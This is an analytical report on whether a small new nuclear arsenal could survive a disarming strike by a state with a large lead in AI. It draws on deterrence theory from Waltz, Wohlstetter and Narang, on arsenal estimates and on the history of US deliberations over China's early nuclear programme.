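# Could a Small New Nuclear Arsenal Survive an Attack by a State with a Large Lead in AI?

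## What a small new nuclear arsenal is and how it could be disarmed

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if some of the weapons would survive the attack and still work. The United States and Russia can fairly safely assume that some of theirs would, because they have thousands of warheads spread over submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, but a state that has only just built the bomb cannot make that assumption.

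A small nuclear state might have ten warheads, six truck-mounted missiles and two airfields from which its aircraft could carry bombs. Its opponent in this example is an AI-leading state, meaning one whose AI is far enough ahead to give it a large advantage in sensing, weapons production or planning. The AI-leading state has many accurate missiles, satellites and drones that watch the smaller state's territory almost continuously, and software that sorts the images as they arrive. In peacetime, the smaller state might keep all its warheads in one guarded depot and all its missile trucks in one garrison, so that the whole force, including the aircraft, occupies four places. With some hours' warning, it could send the warheads, trucks and aircraft to hidden or scattered sites, which is called dispersal. The AI-leading state would then have a dozen or more targets, several of them moving, so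 the arsenal's survival depends heavily on whether the smaller state gets that warning.

Strategists call the opening nuclear attack a first strike and the victim's nuclear reply a second strike, or retaliation. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and the means of launching them, rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce first strike meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate with any nuclear weapons. Damage limitation is the lesser aim of destroying as many weapons as possible so that fewer warheads arrive. Disarming is much harder, as Rafael Loss explains in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (2019), because a single warhead could do unacceptable damage, so the attacker must be certain of destroying or disabling every weapon. If the AI-leading state destroyed nine of the ten warheads, it would have greatly limited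 the possible damage but would not have disarmed its opponent.

Survivability is the chance that some weapons outlast a first strike and can still be launched. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press say states can achieve it through hardening (silos and bunkers), concealment (moving and hiding) and redundancy (having many weapons of several kinds). They argue that more accurate weapons have made hardening less effective. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had roughly a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017, they estimate, the chance was about 90 percent. Better sensors are also making concealment less effective, though more slowly. A new nuclear state lacks redundancy. Lieber and Press still think that states can deploy nuclear forces in ways that protect them, but they expect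 weaker states with small arsenals to struggle to do so.

Whether any weapons would survive depends on trucks, depots and sensors. The chance that some *might* survive could also deter an attack, depending on how much doubt the attacker's leaders have, how much they can tolerate, and how many surviving warheads they would consider too many. This doubt is called first-strike uncertainty and is measured by the probability that the attacker suffers retaliation. Leaders may decide against attacking even if they feel 95 percent sure of success. They may also feel certain, attack, and turn out to be wrong.

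### Why a new arsenal is fragile

The most obvious weakness of a small arsenal is its size. *World nuclear forces* (Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, 2026), the yearly count published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the United States has 3,700 usable warheads and Russia about 4,400. Losing one depot would barely weaken either arsenal, but a state with ten warheads could lose all of them that way.

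Its bases are also hard to keep secret, because nobody can hide an airfield and missile garrisons leave traces. By 2019, Loss reports, private analysts had used commercial satellite photographs to identify many of North Korea's missile bases and likely launch sites, and American intelligence agencies almost certainly knew more.

Pakistan keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda assume that Israel does too. Loss thinks North Korea probably keeps its weapons underground, possibly in pieces, so that the supreme leader has maximum control over them. Separate storage guards against accidents, theft and disloyal officers, but it slows a launch. In a crisis, somebody has to fit the missing components, bring the warhead to the launcher and load it, possibly in view of the opponent's cameras. An attacker has to find both the warheads and the launchers, but if it destroys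 the warhead depot before the warheads are loaded, it can miss a few missile trucks and still disarm the state.

Fuelling can add to the delay. Crews fill many liquid-fuelled missiles shortly before launch, from tanker vehicles parked alongside. A solid-fuelled missile already has its propellant inside, so it needs far less preparation. North Korea's older missiles, including its Scuds and the medium-range Hwasong-7, use liquid fuel, while the intercontinental missiles it first displayed in 2023 and 2024 use solid fuel.

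A new nuclear state may also never have practised the whole sequence of sending the order, confirming it, mounting the warhead, driving the truck out and launching the missile. The individual parts may be unproven too. Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that North Korea has produced an operational nuclear warhead for an intercontinental missile. Pakistan's Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads, has had only a few successful tests, with a gap of more than six years between tests. Even Russia, with its long experience, has had far more failures than successes in test launches of its new Sarmat missile. So some warheads that survived a first strike would probably never reach a target, though an attacker would be rash to plan on that.

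The last weakness is a lack of warning. Launch on warning means firing when an attack is detected, before its warheads arrive. It requires satellites, radars and fast communications. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and is only now building such a system. Kristensen and Korda cite an American assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. A state with ten warheads would probably learn of the attack only when the first weapons landed. Earlier warning would help little while its warheads were stored in a depot.

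### The small arsenals of today

No state has an arsenal as small as ten warheads today. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates of four of the smaller arsenals as of January 2026.

| State | Warheads | Main delivery systems |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | about 60, with material for at least 90 | Land-based missiles from short to intercontinental range |
| Israel | about 90 | F-15 and F-16I aircraft; Jericho ballistic missiles; possibly cruise missiles on submarines |
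| Pakistan | about 170 | Land-based ballistic and cruise missiles (126 launchers); Mirage III/V aircraft (36) |
| India | about 190 | Land-based missiles (88 launchers); Jaguar and Mirage 2000H aircraft (48); ballistic missile submarines |

The Federation of American Scientists also estimates that India has about 190 warheads, including some 30 for missiles still in production, according to Telangana Today's *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026). This only weakly confirms SIPRI's figure, because Kristensen and Korda base their SIPRI tables on their own more detailed work for the federation.

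India is moving out of the fragile class. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) cites Indian media reports that the navy commissioned the submarine on 3 April 2026, though the government had not officially announced it. Kristensen and Korda think that India may have begun to send about a dozen warheads to sea on occasional patrols. North Korea comes closest to the state with ten warheads. It first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has no submarine-launched missile that Kristensen and Korda consider operational. But it has about 60 warheads, and more than 100 launchers for the Hwasong-7 missile alone.

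### What the attacker has to do

A disarming strike has five tasks, roughly in this order: listing every weapon, locating each one, hitting it before it moves or fires, stopping the order to launch, and intercepting whatever survives. AI could help with all five, but with some more than others.

Even listing the weapons in a small arsenal can be hard, as estimates for North Korea show. In August 2026 President Trump said that North Korea had 57 nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that a day later South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, gave parliament a range of 80 to 120. He then said that the range came from a private research institute and was not an official military assessment, according to Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). Secret estimates may well be tighter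 than public ones, but the amount of raw material is uncertain too. The same SIPRI yearbook estimates that North Korea had between 330 and 1,860 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025, a more than fivefold range. The total also keeps rising. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in March 2026 that enrichment was continuing at Kangson and Yongbyon.

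Many launchers can fire either conventional or nuclear warheads. An attacker that cannot tell which launchers carry nuclear warheads has to treat all of them as nuclear, so it may have many targets to hit even if the arsenal is small. AI could combine satellite pictures, intercepted messages and trade records to count warheads more accurately than human analysts could, but it would miss any warhead that left no trace in those sources. If the AI-leading state believes that its opponent has nine warheads when it has ten, it can destroy all nine and still lose a city to the tenth.

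Most hopes for AI concern locating the weapons. Loss examines a scenario by Lieber and Press in which 20 radar satellites cover at least 90 percent of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day, or about one every half hour if evenly spaced. Eight well-positioned drones then keep about 97 percent of the roads under constant watch. Loss objects that the calculation leaves out the work of recognising a truck in the images as a mobile launcher, and that so many images could quickly overwhelm human analysts.

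AI can be used for that work, though Loss doubted in 2019 that it would do it well enough. There are few real photographs of launchers and a great many of ordinary lorries, so an image classifier can achieve high accuracy by almost never reporting a launcher. Loss was judging the image recognition of 2019, and AI has improved enormously since. Loss also argued that nobody can prove such a system works against a real opponent without using it on one, and that objection has held up better. In this case, the test would risk nuclear war. Sensors watching roads also can't detect a launcher parked in a tunnel.

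The attacker then has to hit everything at nearly the same moment, because after the first explosion every surviving crew will know to move or fire. AI can improve guidance and shorten the time between a sighting and a shot, but it does not replace missiles and aircraft. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a 2025 SIPRI paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, stress that even with AI a counterforce strike needs substantial conventional or nuclear forces to destroy hardened and dispersed targets. A state that leads in AI could have plenty of those forces. The smaller state's best protection at this stage is to have moved its weapons since they were last sighted.

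An attacker could try to stop the launch order through decapitation, an attack on leaders or communications meant to prevent retaliation. This appeals to an attacker because it could prevent the launch of even those weapons missing from its target list. But more data helps least here. The SIPRI paper uses an old distinction between puzzles, which more information can solve, and mysteries, such as what a leader intends. A leader who expects to be killed can tell missile crews in advance to fire if they lose contact. An attacker that does not know of this instruction may cause the launch it meant to prevent.

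The attacker's last chance to stop a missile is to intercept it after launch, which also works against weapons the attacker never listed as targets. Software is well suited to calculating where a ballistic missile will land, because physical laws determine the impact point. The attacker is limited by its hardware, including how many interceptors it has, where they are and how often they hit.

Chernavskikh and Palayer conclude that large and varied arsenals are likely to stay relatively secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. The state with ten warheads is in a far worse position than any of those three.

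### Three things an arsenal might prevent

People often ask whether a small arsenal "deters" without saying what it is meant to deter. The narrowest aim is to deter a disarming strike. Because such an attack uses or targets nuclear weapons and leaves the victim with little to lose, a threat to fire back with whatever survives is easy to believe.

Resisting coercion is harder. Suppose the AI-leading state demands a disputed island and makes it known that it could probably destroy all ten warheads. It doesn't have to be certain of that or intend to try. Loss cites some scholars who hold that nuclear superiority gives a state greater resolve than its opponent in such bargaining. If they are right, the owner of a small arsenal could give way even if the arsenal were safe from attack.

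Deterring conventional war is a different job, because it requires a believable threat to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan's experience shows the limits of such a threat. Its roughly 170 warheads did not prevent India from striking its air and missile bases with conventional weapons in May 2025, although both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. Kristensen and Korda assess that those bases have nuclear missions. The case also shows that an arsenal's jobs overlap, since a conventional campaign can wear down a nuclear force one launcher at a time without any single attack that looks like a first strike.

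North Korean state media credit the country's "nuclear shield and sword" with sparing it an operation like the war that the United States and Israel launched on Iran at the end of February 2026, according to Gulf Times' *Why North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a growing worry*. The United States and Israel justified that war as a way to keep Iran from building nuclear weapons. The contrast between the two countries is suggestive, though the claim comes from an interested party. North Korea's bombs may have kept it from being attacked, but it also has artillery within range of Seoul and a treaty with China, and it had this protection before it had any bombs.

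## How many surviving warheads are enough to deter

A state with ten warheads cannot guarantee that any would survive a disarming strike. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether deterrence requires that guarantee. Supporters of minimum deterrence think a small force able to destroy a few cities is enough to prevent attack. Supporters of existential deterrence think even less is needed, because the mere existence of usable nuclear weapons makes opponents cautious.

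### The argument for a small force

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of the argument. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons are small and light, so even a weak state can hide them and move them around.
2. An attacker that wants to destroy all of them must know how many there are, where each one is, and that none will move or fire before the strike arrives. It must also be sure that it knows all this.
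3. A few warheads on a few cities would cost the attacker more than it could gain by attacking.
4. Leaders do not accept even a slight risk of a loss that large.

An attacker needs to be nearly certain of destroying every warhead, and it does not attack because it cannot be. Waltz cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee all of them. In 1979 an analyst writing as Justin Galen judged that the Soviet Union had almost certainly located virtually every Chinese missile, aircraft and weapons store. Waltz thought the word "virtually" was decisive, because it meant that some weapons might have been missed. He asked what the Soviet Union could gain that would be worth losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, when it could not be sure that it would not lose Moscow too.

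Waltz also thought American officials had greatly overestimated how much damage a country must threaten to deter an attack. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as the loss of at least a fifth of its population and half its industry. Waltz doubted that Libya, for instance, would attack Israel's arsenal if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

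On this view, a force only has to *appear* able to survive. A small state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals infer a larger number. Waltz adds that the force must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, or be prone to accidental or unauthorised use.

A large lead in AI could make hidden weapons much easier to find and count, which threatens the first half of Waltz's argument. It does not affect the second half, because the loss of a city would be no easier to bear.

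*Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013), a study of China's nuclear strategy, cites several writers who reached similar conclusions. McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, argued that thermonuclear weapons make a kill rate very near 100 percent necessary. He coined the term "existential deterrence", but he was writing about the two superpowers and assumed that both had forces that would survive, an assumption that a new arsenal does not meet. The historian Marc Trachtenberg dropped that assumption, so his argument does apply to a new arsenal. He argued that any armed conflict might escalate to nuclear war, and that this risk alone makes states more prudent.

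Devin Hagerty introduced the idea of first-strike uncertainty in his study of the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, and thought that even a little of it was enough to deter. Avery Goldstein argued much the same about China, whose forces were weak but hard to eliminate with confidence.

Wu finds Goldstein too optimistic, because the risk to an attacker just after China's first test was barely above zero, and a risk that small might deter nobody. He also argues that Lieber and Press make the opposite mistake by assuming that American intelligence about China was perfect. Wu adapts the Cold War question of how much is enough, asking how uncertain an attacker must be to be deterred. He looks for the answer in what China's rivals believed as its arsenal grew.

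Assured retaliation, the top level of Wu's scale, is the ability to strike back even after a surprise attack under the worst assumptions. Wu lists four ways to get it: a very large number of weapons, quiet submarines with at least one always at sea, silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or mobile missiles that keep moving at random. He thinks constant random movement is very hard in practice. A state with ten warheads and six trucks can't do any of these, so it has to rely on the attacker doubting that a first strike would destroy every warhead.

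### How much doubt is enough

Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, reckoned in a remark quoted by Wu that 5 percent credibility of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that it took 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. His figures were not measurements, and they concerned America's willingness to retaliate rather than whether its weapons would survive. But his remark also fits small arsenals well. An enemy weighs a small chance of disaster against a modest gain, while people who depend on the deterrent want to be nearly sure that it works. A small nuclear state may have no allies to reassure, but its own leaders may want to be nearly sure, and keep building long after they have enough warheads to deter.

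A simple calculation shows where a figure like 5 percent could come from. Let *G* be what the attacker gains from a disarming strike, *D* the damage it suffers if the victim retaliates, and *p* the probability of retaliation. Attacking pays only if

*G* > *p* × *D*

so any *p* above *G*/*D* should deter. Suppose that the damage is worth 100 and the gain is worth 5. A risk of retaliation above 5 percent then deters the attack. An attacker that valued its cities at 1,000 on the same scale would hold back at half of one percent.

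The gain, *G*, can vary enormously. Waltz distinguishes preventive war, which a stronger state starts against a weaker one that is gaining strength, from pre-emption, which is meant to blunt an attack that seems imminent. Both motives raise *G*. The table uses invented numbers and keeps the damage from retaliation at 100.

| What the attacker believes | Value of striking now | Risk of retaliation that deters |
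|---|---|---|
| The rival is a nuisance and will remain one | 5 | Above 5% |
| There is a 10% chance of a later war, in which the rival's larger arsenal would do damage of 300 | 5 + 30 = 35 | Above 35% |
| There is a 50% chance that the rival will fire all its weapons this week, doing damage of 400 | 5 + 200 = 205 | None |

In the last row, even certain retaliation by the surviving weapons would harm the attacker less than waiting would. Uncertainty about the outcome of a first strike deters an attacker only if it expects to be reasonably safe when it holds back.

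In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described deterrence as a matter of comparative risks. Soviet leaders who feared defeat in a peripheral war, a spreading revolt or an American attack might sensibly decide that a surprise strike was the smaller risk. Loss sees a similar danger in AI, because image recognition that cannot guarantee a disarming strike might still look "good enough" to leaders who believe an enemy attack is imminent.

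Waltz was impatient with such scenarios, asking how a state would become so desperate and what other states would be doing in the meantime, since nobody wants to corner a nuclear-armed state. He conceded that striking first out of fear of an imminent attack was not a silly idea. But he thought preventive strikes achieve less than they seem to, because the victim can start again. He judged that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear facility in 1981 had made Arab states more determined to build weapons. Unless the attacker is prepared to strike repeatedly or occupy the country, it gains only a delay. If the delay removed half of the later danger in the table's middle row, striking would be worth 20 instead of 35, and a 20 percent risk would be enough to deter it.

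If a small state sends its missile trucks out of the garrison during a crisis, some are more likely to survive. But the move may also convince the AI-leading state that war has begun, which would give that state more reason to strike immediately.

More surviving warheads raise both *p*, because at least one is more likely to arrive, and *D*, because several may arrive and do more damage. But the first few probably matter most. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told President Eisenhower that eight bombs would put an end to the United Kingdom, according to *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, Craig and Amadae's 2021 review of Lieber and Press's book of the same name. Larger countries can absorb more damage. Waltz estimated that a major attack on the ten largest Soviet cities would hit a quarter of the country's industrial capacity and a quarter of its urban population,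 and he thought that China needed only to appear capable of such an attack. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered extremely well. No calculation can settle how much damage a particular leader would accept, so a small state has to guess, and it would be unwise to assume that every opponent would find eight bombs as ruinous as Macmillan did.

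### Getting from survival to retaliation

Wohlstetter was writing against people who thought ten bombs were enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that aggression would still be folly if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. He put the chance of one bomber surviving at about one in a million, even if the ten stood at separate sites in extremely strong shelters. At those odds, the attacker's expected damage from retaliation is practically zero, so almost any gain would justify an attack.

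His calculation assumes that the attacker knows where the bombers are, while Waltz's argument assumes that it doesn't. Much of their disagreement over small forces comes from this difference, so better sensing could matter more than additional warheads to a state that leads in AI.

Survival is also only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter thought a retaliatory force had to clear. It must:

- operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
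- survive the attack;
- make and communicate the decision to retaliate;
- reach enemy territory;
- get through the enemy's air and missile defences;
- destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation.

Doubts about each stage of retaliation compound. Suppose the AI-leading state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that one missile survives, a 70 percent chance that its crew can receive a launch order, a 60 percent chance that the missile works, and a 50 percent chance that it gets past the defences. The state would then put the chance of a nuclear explosion on its territory at 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 8.4 percent. That would deter it if its gain from attacking equalled 5 percent of the loss from such an explosion, but not if the gain equalled 10 percent.

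Wohlstetter also warned his readers not to confuse their own uncertainty with the enemy's. An aggressor can watch how the other side performs at each hurdle and choose the moment when it is least uncertain. Wu, by contrast, thinks each side knows its own weaknesses and tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate, so both behave cautiously. Years of AI-assisted surveillance would favour Wohlstetter's view, at least on truck movements, but would reveal much less about what a leader has privately told the missile crews.

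According to *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff*, the physicist P. M. S. Blackett objected that Wohlstetter and others had offered no convincing evidence that a nearly perfect Soviet first strike was technically possible. It was reasonable to expect them to prove this, but Blackett's own earlier calculations had been wrong. Wohlstetter noted that in 1956 Blackett had assumed hydrogen bombs could not be made small enough for intercontinental missiles, when the fact that they could was still secret. A small state judging a rival's AI from public information could easily make the same kind of mistake.

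Wohlstetter thought deterrence was feasible, but he was advising a superpower. He estimated that a missile costing perhaps $16 million could eliminate an unprotected bomber squadron costing $500 million over five years. Even after allowing for unreliable and inaccurate missiles, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. A poor state can't overcome that disadvantage simply by building more bases.

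### Would a small state really fire back?

The 8.4 percent figure assumes that the smaller state's leader would want to retaliate. Suppose the AI-leading state has destroyed nine of his ten warheads. He could fire the last one at a city, but this would not bring back anything he has lost, and the AI-leading state could then destroy all of his cities. Waltz acknowledges that a ruthless aggressor might attack believing that its victim will reason this way.

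Waltz argues that an attacker cannot safely rely on a state not retaliating. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state does not have to prove that it would retaliate, so long as there is a real possibility that it might. Waltz also argues that weak states can make their threats believable more easily than strong ones, because they are protecting themselves rather than distant allies and can lose so much so quickly in a conventional war that a desperate response is plausible.

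This argument is persuasive if the attack threatens to destroy the state or its government, but less so if the attack is limited. Loss notes that increasingly accurate conventional weapons might destroy targets that once required nuclear ones, and that leaders who expect fewer casualties might be more willing to strike. A state with a large lead in AI could destroy nine of ten warheads with conventional missiles, kill few civilians, and promise to leave the government in place unless it fires the tenth. The attacked state's leader would then have a strong reason not to fire.

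If the attacker sees only a 50 percent chance that the defender's leader would fire, the risk falls from 8.4 to 4.2 percent, which is below the 5 percent threshold. That doubt would matter far less against a large arsenal, because if retaliation were otherwise certain, a 50 percent chance of restraint would still leave a 50 percent chance of disaster. Waltz writes that courage matters more than the balance of forces, but he assumes that both sides already have weapons that would survive an attack.

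The threat is therefore most believable when the leaders expect to be killed or overthrown anyway, or when they may have ordered the crews in advance to fire. But advance orders conflict with Waltz's condition that nobody should be able to use the weapons without authority.

### Why nuclear states keep competing

Lieber and Press argue that nuclear states have plainly kept trying to gain an advantage over one another, though they should have stopped if small forces deterred as easily as Waltz believed. Craig and Amadae report that Lieber and Press distinguish four standards, which in ascending order are existential deterrence, minimum deterrence, assured retaliation and assured destruction. By their dating, the Soviet Union had an existential deterrent from 1950 to 1955 and a minimum deterrent from 1956 to 1960. It reached assured retaliation in 1962, and mutual assured destruction began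 in 1965. Even in the 1960s, American leaders still aimed to win through a rapid disarming strike. Lieber and Press reason that states compete to obtain assured retaliation and to deny it to others, and that they keep looking for ways to limit damage even when a rival has it. They add that China in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria in 1973, and Argentina in the Falklands all attacked nuclear-armed states or their forces.

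Craig and Amadae are not convinced, because none of those attacks was a major war between nuclear powers, which is what nuclear weapons supposedly prevent. They also object to treating military planners and political leaders as one actor. The American military planned throughout the Cold War to win a nuclear war, but in the Berlin and Cuban crises, American leaders made large concessions to avoid one, despite having massive nuclear superiority.

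D'Ambruoso (2023), in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, makes a similar argument about the present. He accepts that the sceptics may be right about some of the technology but thinks they misjudge the politics, citing American restraint towards North Korea's small arsenal. North Korea's artillery and its treaty with China could also explain that restraint. The Cold War crises are better evidence that leaders become cautious when war is close. But a later, less cautious leader would still have the weapons that planners acquire.

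### Narang's test

The political scientist Vipin Narang tried to measure how much nuclear weapons deter. Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter?*, complains that earlier researchers had treated all nuclear states as equivalent once they had the bomb. He compared their postures instead, meaning how they deploy their weapons and what they threaten to do with them. He sorted the smaller nuclear powers into three groups:

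- States with a *catalytic* posture use the prospect of going nuclear to make a patron, usually the United States, intervene on their behalf.
- States with an *assured retaliation* posture threaten a nuclear response to a nuclear attack.
- States with an *asymmetric escalation* posture threaten to use nuclear weapons first, against a conventional attack.

Narang developed the work into a book on France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa, which he discusses with McAllister, Coe and colleagues (2015) in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17*. His data set follows more than a million pairs of states from year to year. He compares the postures by how often other states started disputes with a nuclear power and how intense those disputes became. He controls for the balance of conventional strength using each state's share of a standard index of national capabilities.

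Only asymmetric escalation deterred opponents both from starting conflicts and from escalating them. Small arsenals had little success, and even assured retaliation failed to deter intense conventional conflict.

Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, called the statistics the weakest part of the book. A dangerous neighbour can influence a state's choice of posture and also make an attack more likely, but the analysis does not measure that danger separately. A catalytic state might therefore suffer attacks because of its neighbours rather than its posture. Narang replied that the balance of conventional strength already captures much of the danger. He added that states tend to choose asymmetric escalation because they face a high risk of conflict, so his estimate of its effect is probably too low. This defends the result for asymmetric escalation well, but it does less to explain why catalytic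 states fared badly. Narang acknowledges in the book that the statistics do not establish cause and effect, and he relies on case studies to support them.

The most useful case is Pakistan, which changed from a catalytic to an asymmetric escalation posture in 1998 while India's posture stayed the same. *Posturing for Peace?* (Narang 2009) uses this change to isolate the effect of posture. India deployed troops in the crises of 1986–87 and 1990, before the change, but acted cautiously in those of 1999, 2001–02 and 2008, after it. However, both countries also tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998, so posture was not the only thing that changed. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, points out that India did not invade in the earlier crises either. He thinks Pakistan's bombs could not reasonably be expected to prevent troop movements inside India. He also questions counting India as an assured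 retaliation state from 1974, because it had no weapon ready for use until 1988.

The posture that performed best in Narang's test also failed to prevent India's strikes on Pakistani bases in May 2025.

Narang's results concern conventional conflict, so they do not refute Waltz's claim that a small force can prevent a disarming strike. Statistics can't test that claim directly. Loss observed in 2019 that no country had ever attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal, and India was not trying to disarm Pakistan in 2025. Narang's work does count against the broader claim that having a few bombs is enough to keep a state out of war.

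### Attacks too small to answer

A government under blockade still has a great deal to lose, while a disarming strike may leave it with little. Suppose a blockade is worth 2 to the AI-leading state and has a 1 percent chance of ending in a nuclear explosion on its territory. With damage still at 100, the expected damage is 1, so the AI-leading state gains from the blockade. The same weapons that deter a disarming strike could fail to stop the blockade, because it would be suicidal for the small state to fire them over lost cargo.

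Waltz himself writes that nuclear weapons do not deter where little is at stake. He gives the example of South-East Asia, where the United States could fight for years because neither superpower had a vital interest at stake. Elsewhere he describes how little nuclear threats achieve over small matters. In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, seemed to threaten massive retaliation against fairly minor provocations, but that spring Vietnamese forces besieged and took the French base at Dien Bien Phu. Disputed territory is also hard to protect with nuclear threats. Waltz quotes Steven Rosen, who found it difficult to imagine Israel committing national suicide to keep Hebron or Mount Hermon. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional assault, so both alliances evidently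 had doubts about relying on nuclear threats.

Sabotage is even harder to deter. When a guidance system fails or a fuel store burns, the victim may not know who was responsible, or even whether it was an attack. Yet sabotage can make a later disarming strike less risky for the attacker. If it halved the chance that a surviving missile works, from 60 to 30 percent, the risk of retaliation in the earlier example would fall from 8.4 to 4.2 percent. Small conventional raids on launchers or radars could lower the risk in the same way.

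The small state could adopt asymmetric escalation, which means threatening to use nuclear weapons first. Alexandre Debs, who also reviewed Narang's book, warns that such threats can prevent a crisis but increase the risk of catastrophe if one happens. They are particularly dangerous for a state with ten vulnerable warheads. To make the threat believable, it has to keep weapons ready for early use. If the state leading in AI sees those preparations, it has more reason to expect a nuclear attack, and therefore to attempt the disarming strike that the arsenal was supposed to prevent.

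## What China's rivals did when its arsenal was new

China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 and took another twenty years to build a nuclear force its own leaders trusted. For much of that time both superpowers were hostile to China, and officials in both discussed destroying its nuclear programme, but neither did so. The surviving records give some idea of whether China's weak nuclear force or something else held them back, though the American records are much fuller than the Soviet ones.

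### American plans to stop the first bomb

President Kennedy told one adviser that a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) uses declassified documents to show that he also considered acting against China's nuclear program. William Foster, his arms control director, recalled him musing that an "anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them. In 1963, CIA and Pentagon officials considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons plants. The Chiefs admitted that even open military force might not work.

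The United States would have preferred to act with the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China and withdrawn its advisers in 1960. But Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, showed no interest when Kennedy raised the matter in 1961, and the Soviet ambassador rebuffed McGeorge Bundy in May 1963. Bundy still favored action in 1964, when he wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible pre-emptive strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

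The case against a strike came mainly from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, summarises Johnson's secret paper of April 1964, which made three main objections:

- A Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks".
- China could present an attack as a racist attempt to keep non-white countries weak.
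- American intelligence was too poor to guarantee that the bombers would hit every important plant. If China then went on to build weapons anyway, the United States would have paid the political price for nothing.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China by the United States alone, though they were still willing to act jointly with the Soviet Union. Johnson was campaigning for election at the time.

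China had no bomb at the time, so fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain the US decision not to strike. Robert Johnson's worry about missed plants resembles the uncertainty of a first strike, but a missed plant meant a Chinese bomb a few years later rather than the loss of an American city. Even with such low stakes, this doubt could be decisive because Johnson expected a nuclear China to behave cautiously and so saw little to gain from a strike. The Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs, by contrast, warned in October 1964 that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. A president who believed that forecast would have had a much stronger reason to strike.

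American officials did not expect the first Chinese bombs to restrict them much either. A State Department study quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) concluded that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. In 1962 an Air Force general, John Cary, had warned that China's nuclear forces might be so vulnerable that they would invite an American counterforce attack. After the test, according to Burr and Richelson, senior officials no longer thought force was viable unless China first committed major aggression. China could not yet have retaliated, so the political objections must have deterred these officials more than the new bomb did.

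### A bomb without much of a force

The 1964 device sat on a tower, and China had no means of delivering it. In May 1965 a bomber dropped China's first usable bomb in a test, and in October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead. The table follows Wu's account of the main weapons.

| Weapon | Entered service | Range | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-6 bomber | 1965 | 5,760 km | Poor chance of getting past air defences |
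| DF-2A missile | 1966 | 1,250 km | Crews had to fire it within hours of fuelling; needed fixed equipment |
| DF-3 missile | 1971 | 2,650 km | Mobile, but slow to prepare and followed by many service trucks |
| DF-5 missile | 1981 | 12,000 km | Very few, in fixed silos that depended on camouflage |

Chinese leaders had a low opinion of the H-6 bomber and the DF-2A missile. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme, called the H-6 clumsy, slow and vulnerable, and agreed to build it largely because engineers and crews needed the practice. He said that the DF-2, the DF-2A's predecessor, would at least "embolden ourselves". From north-eastern China the DF-2A could reach American bases in Japan and South Korea and several cities in the Soviet Far East, but nowhere near Moscow.

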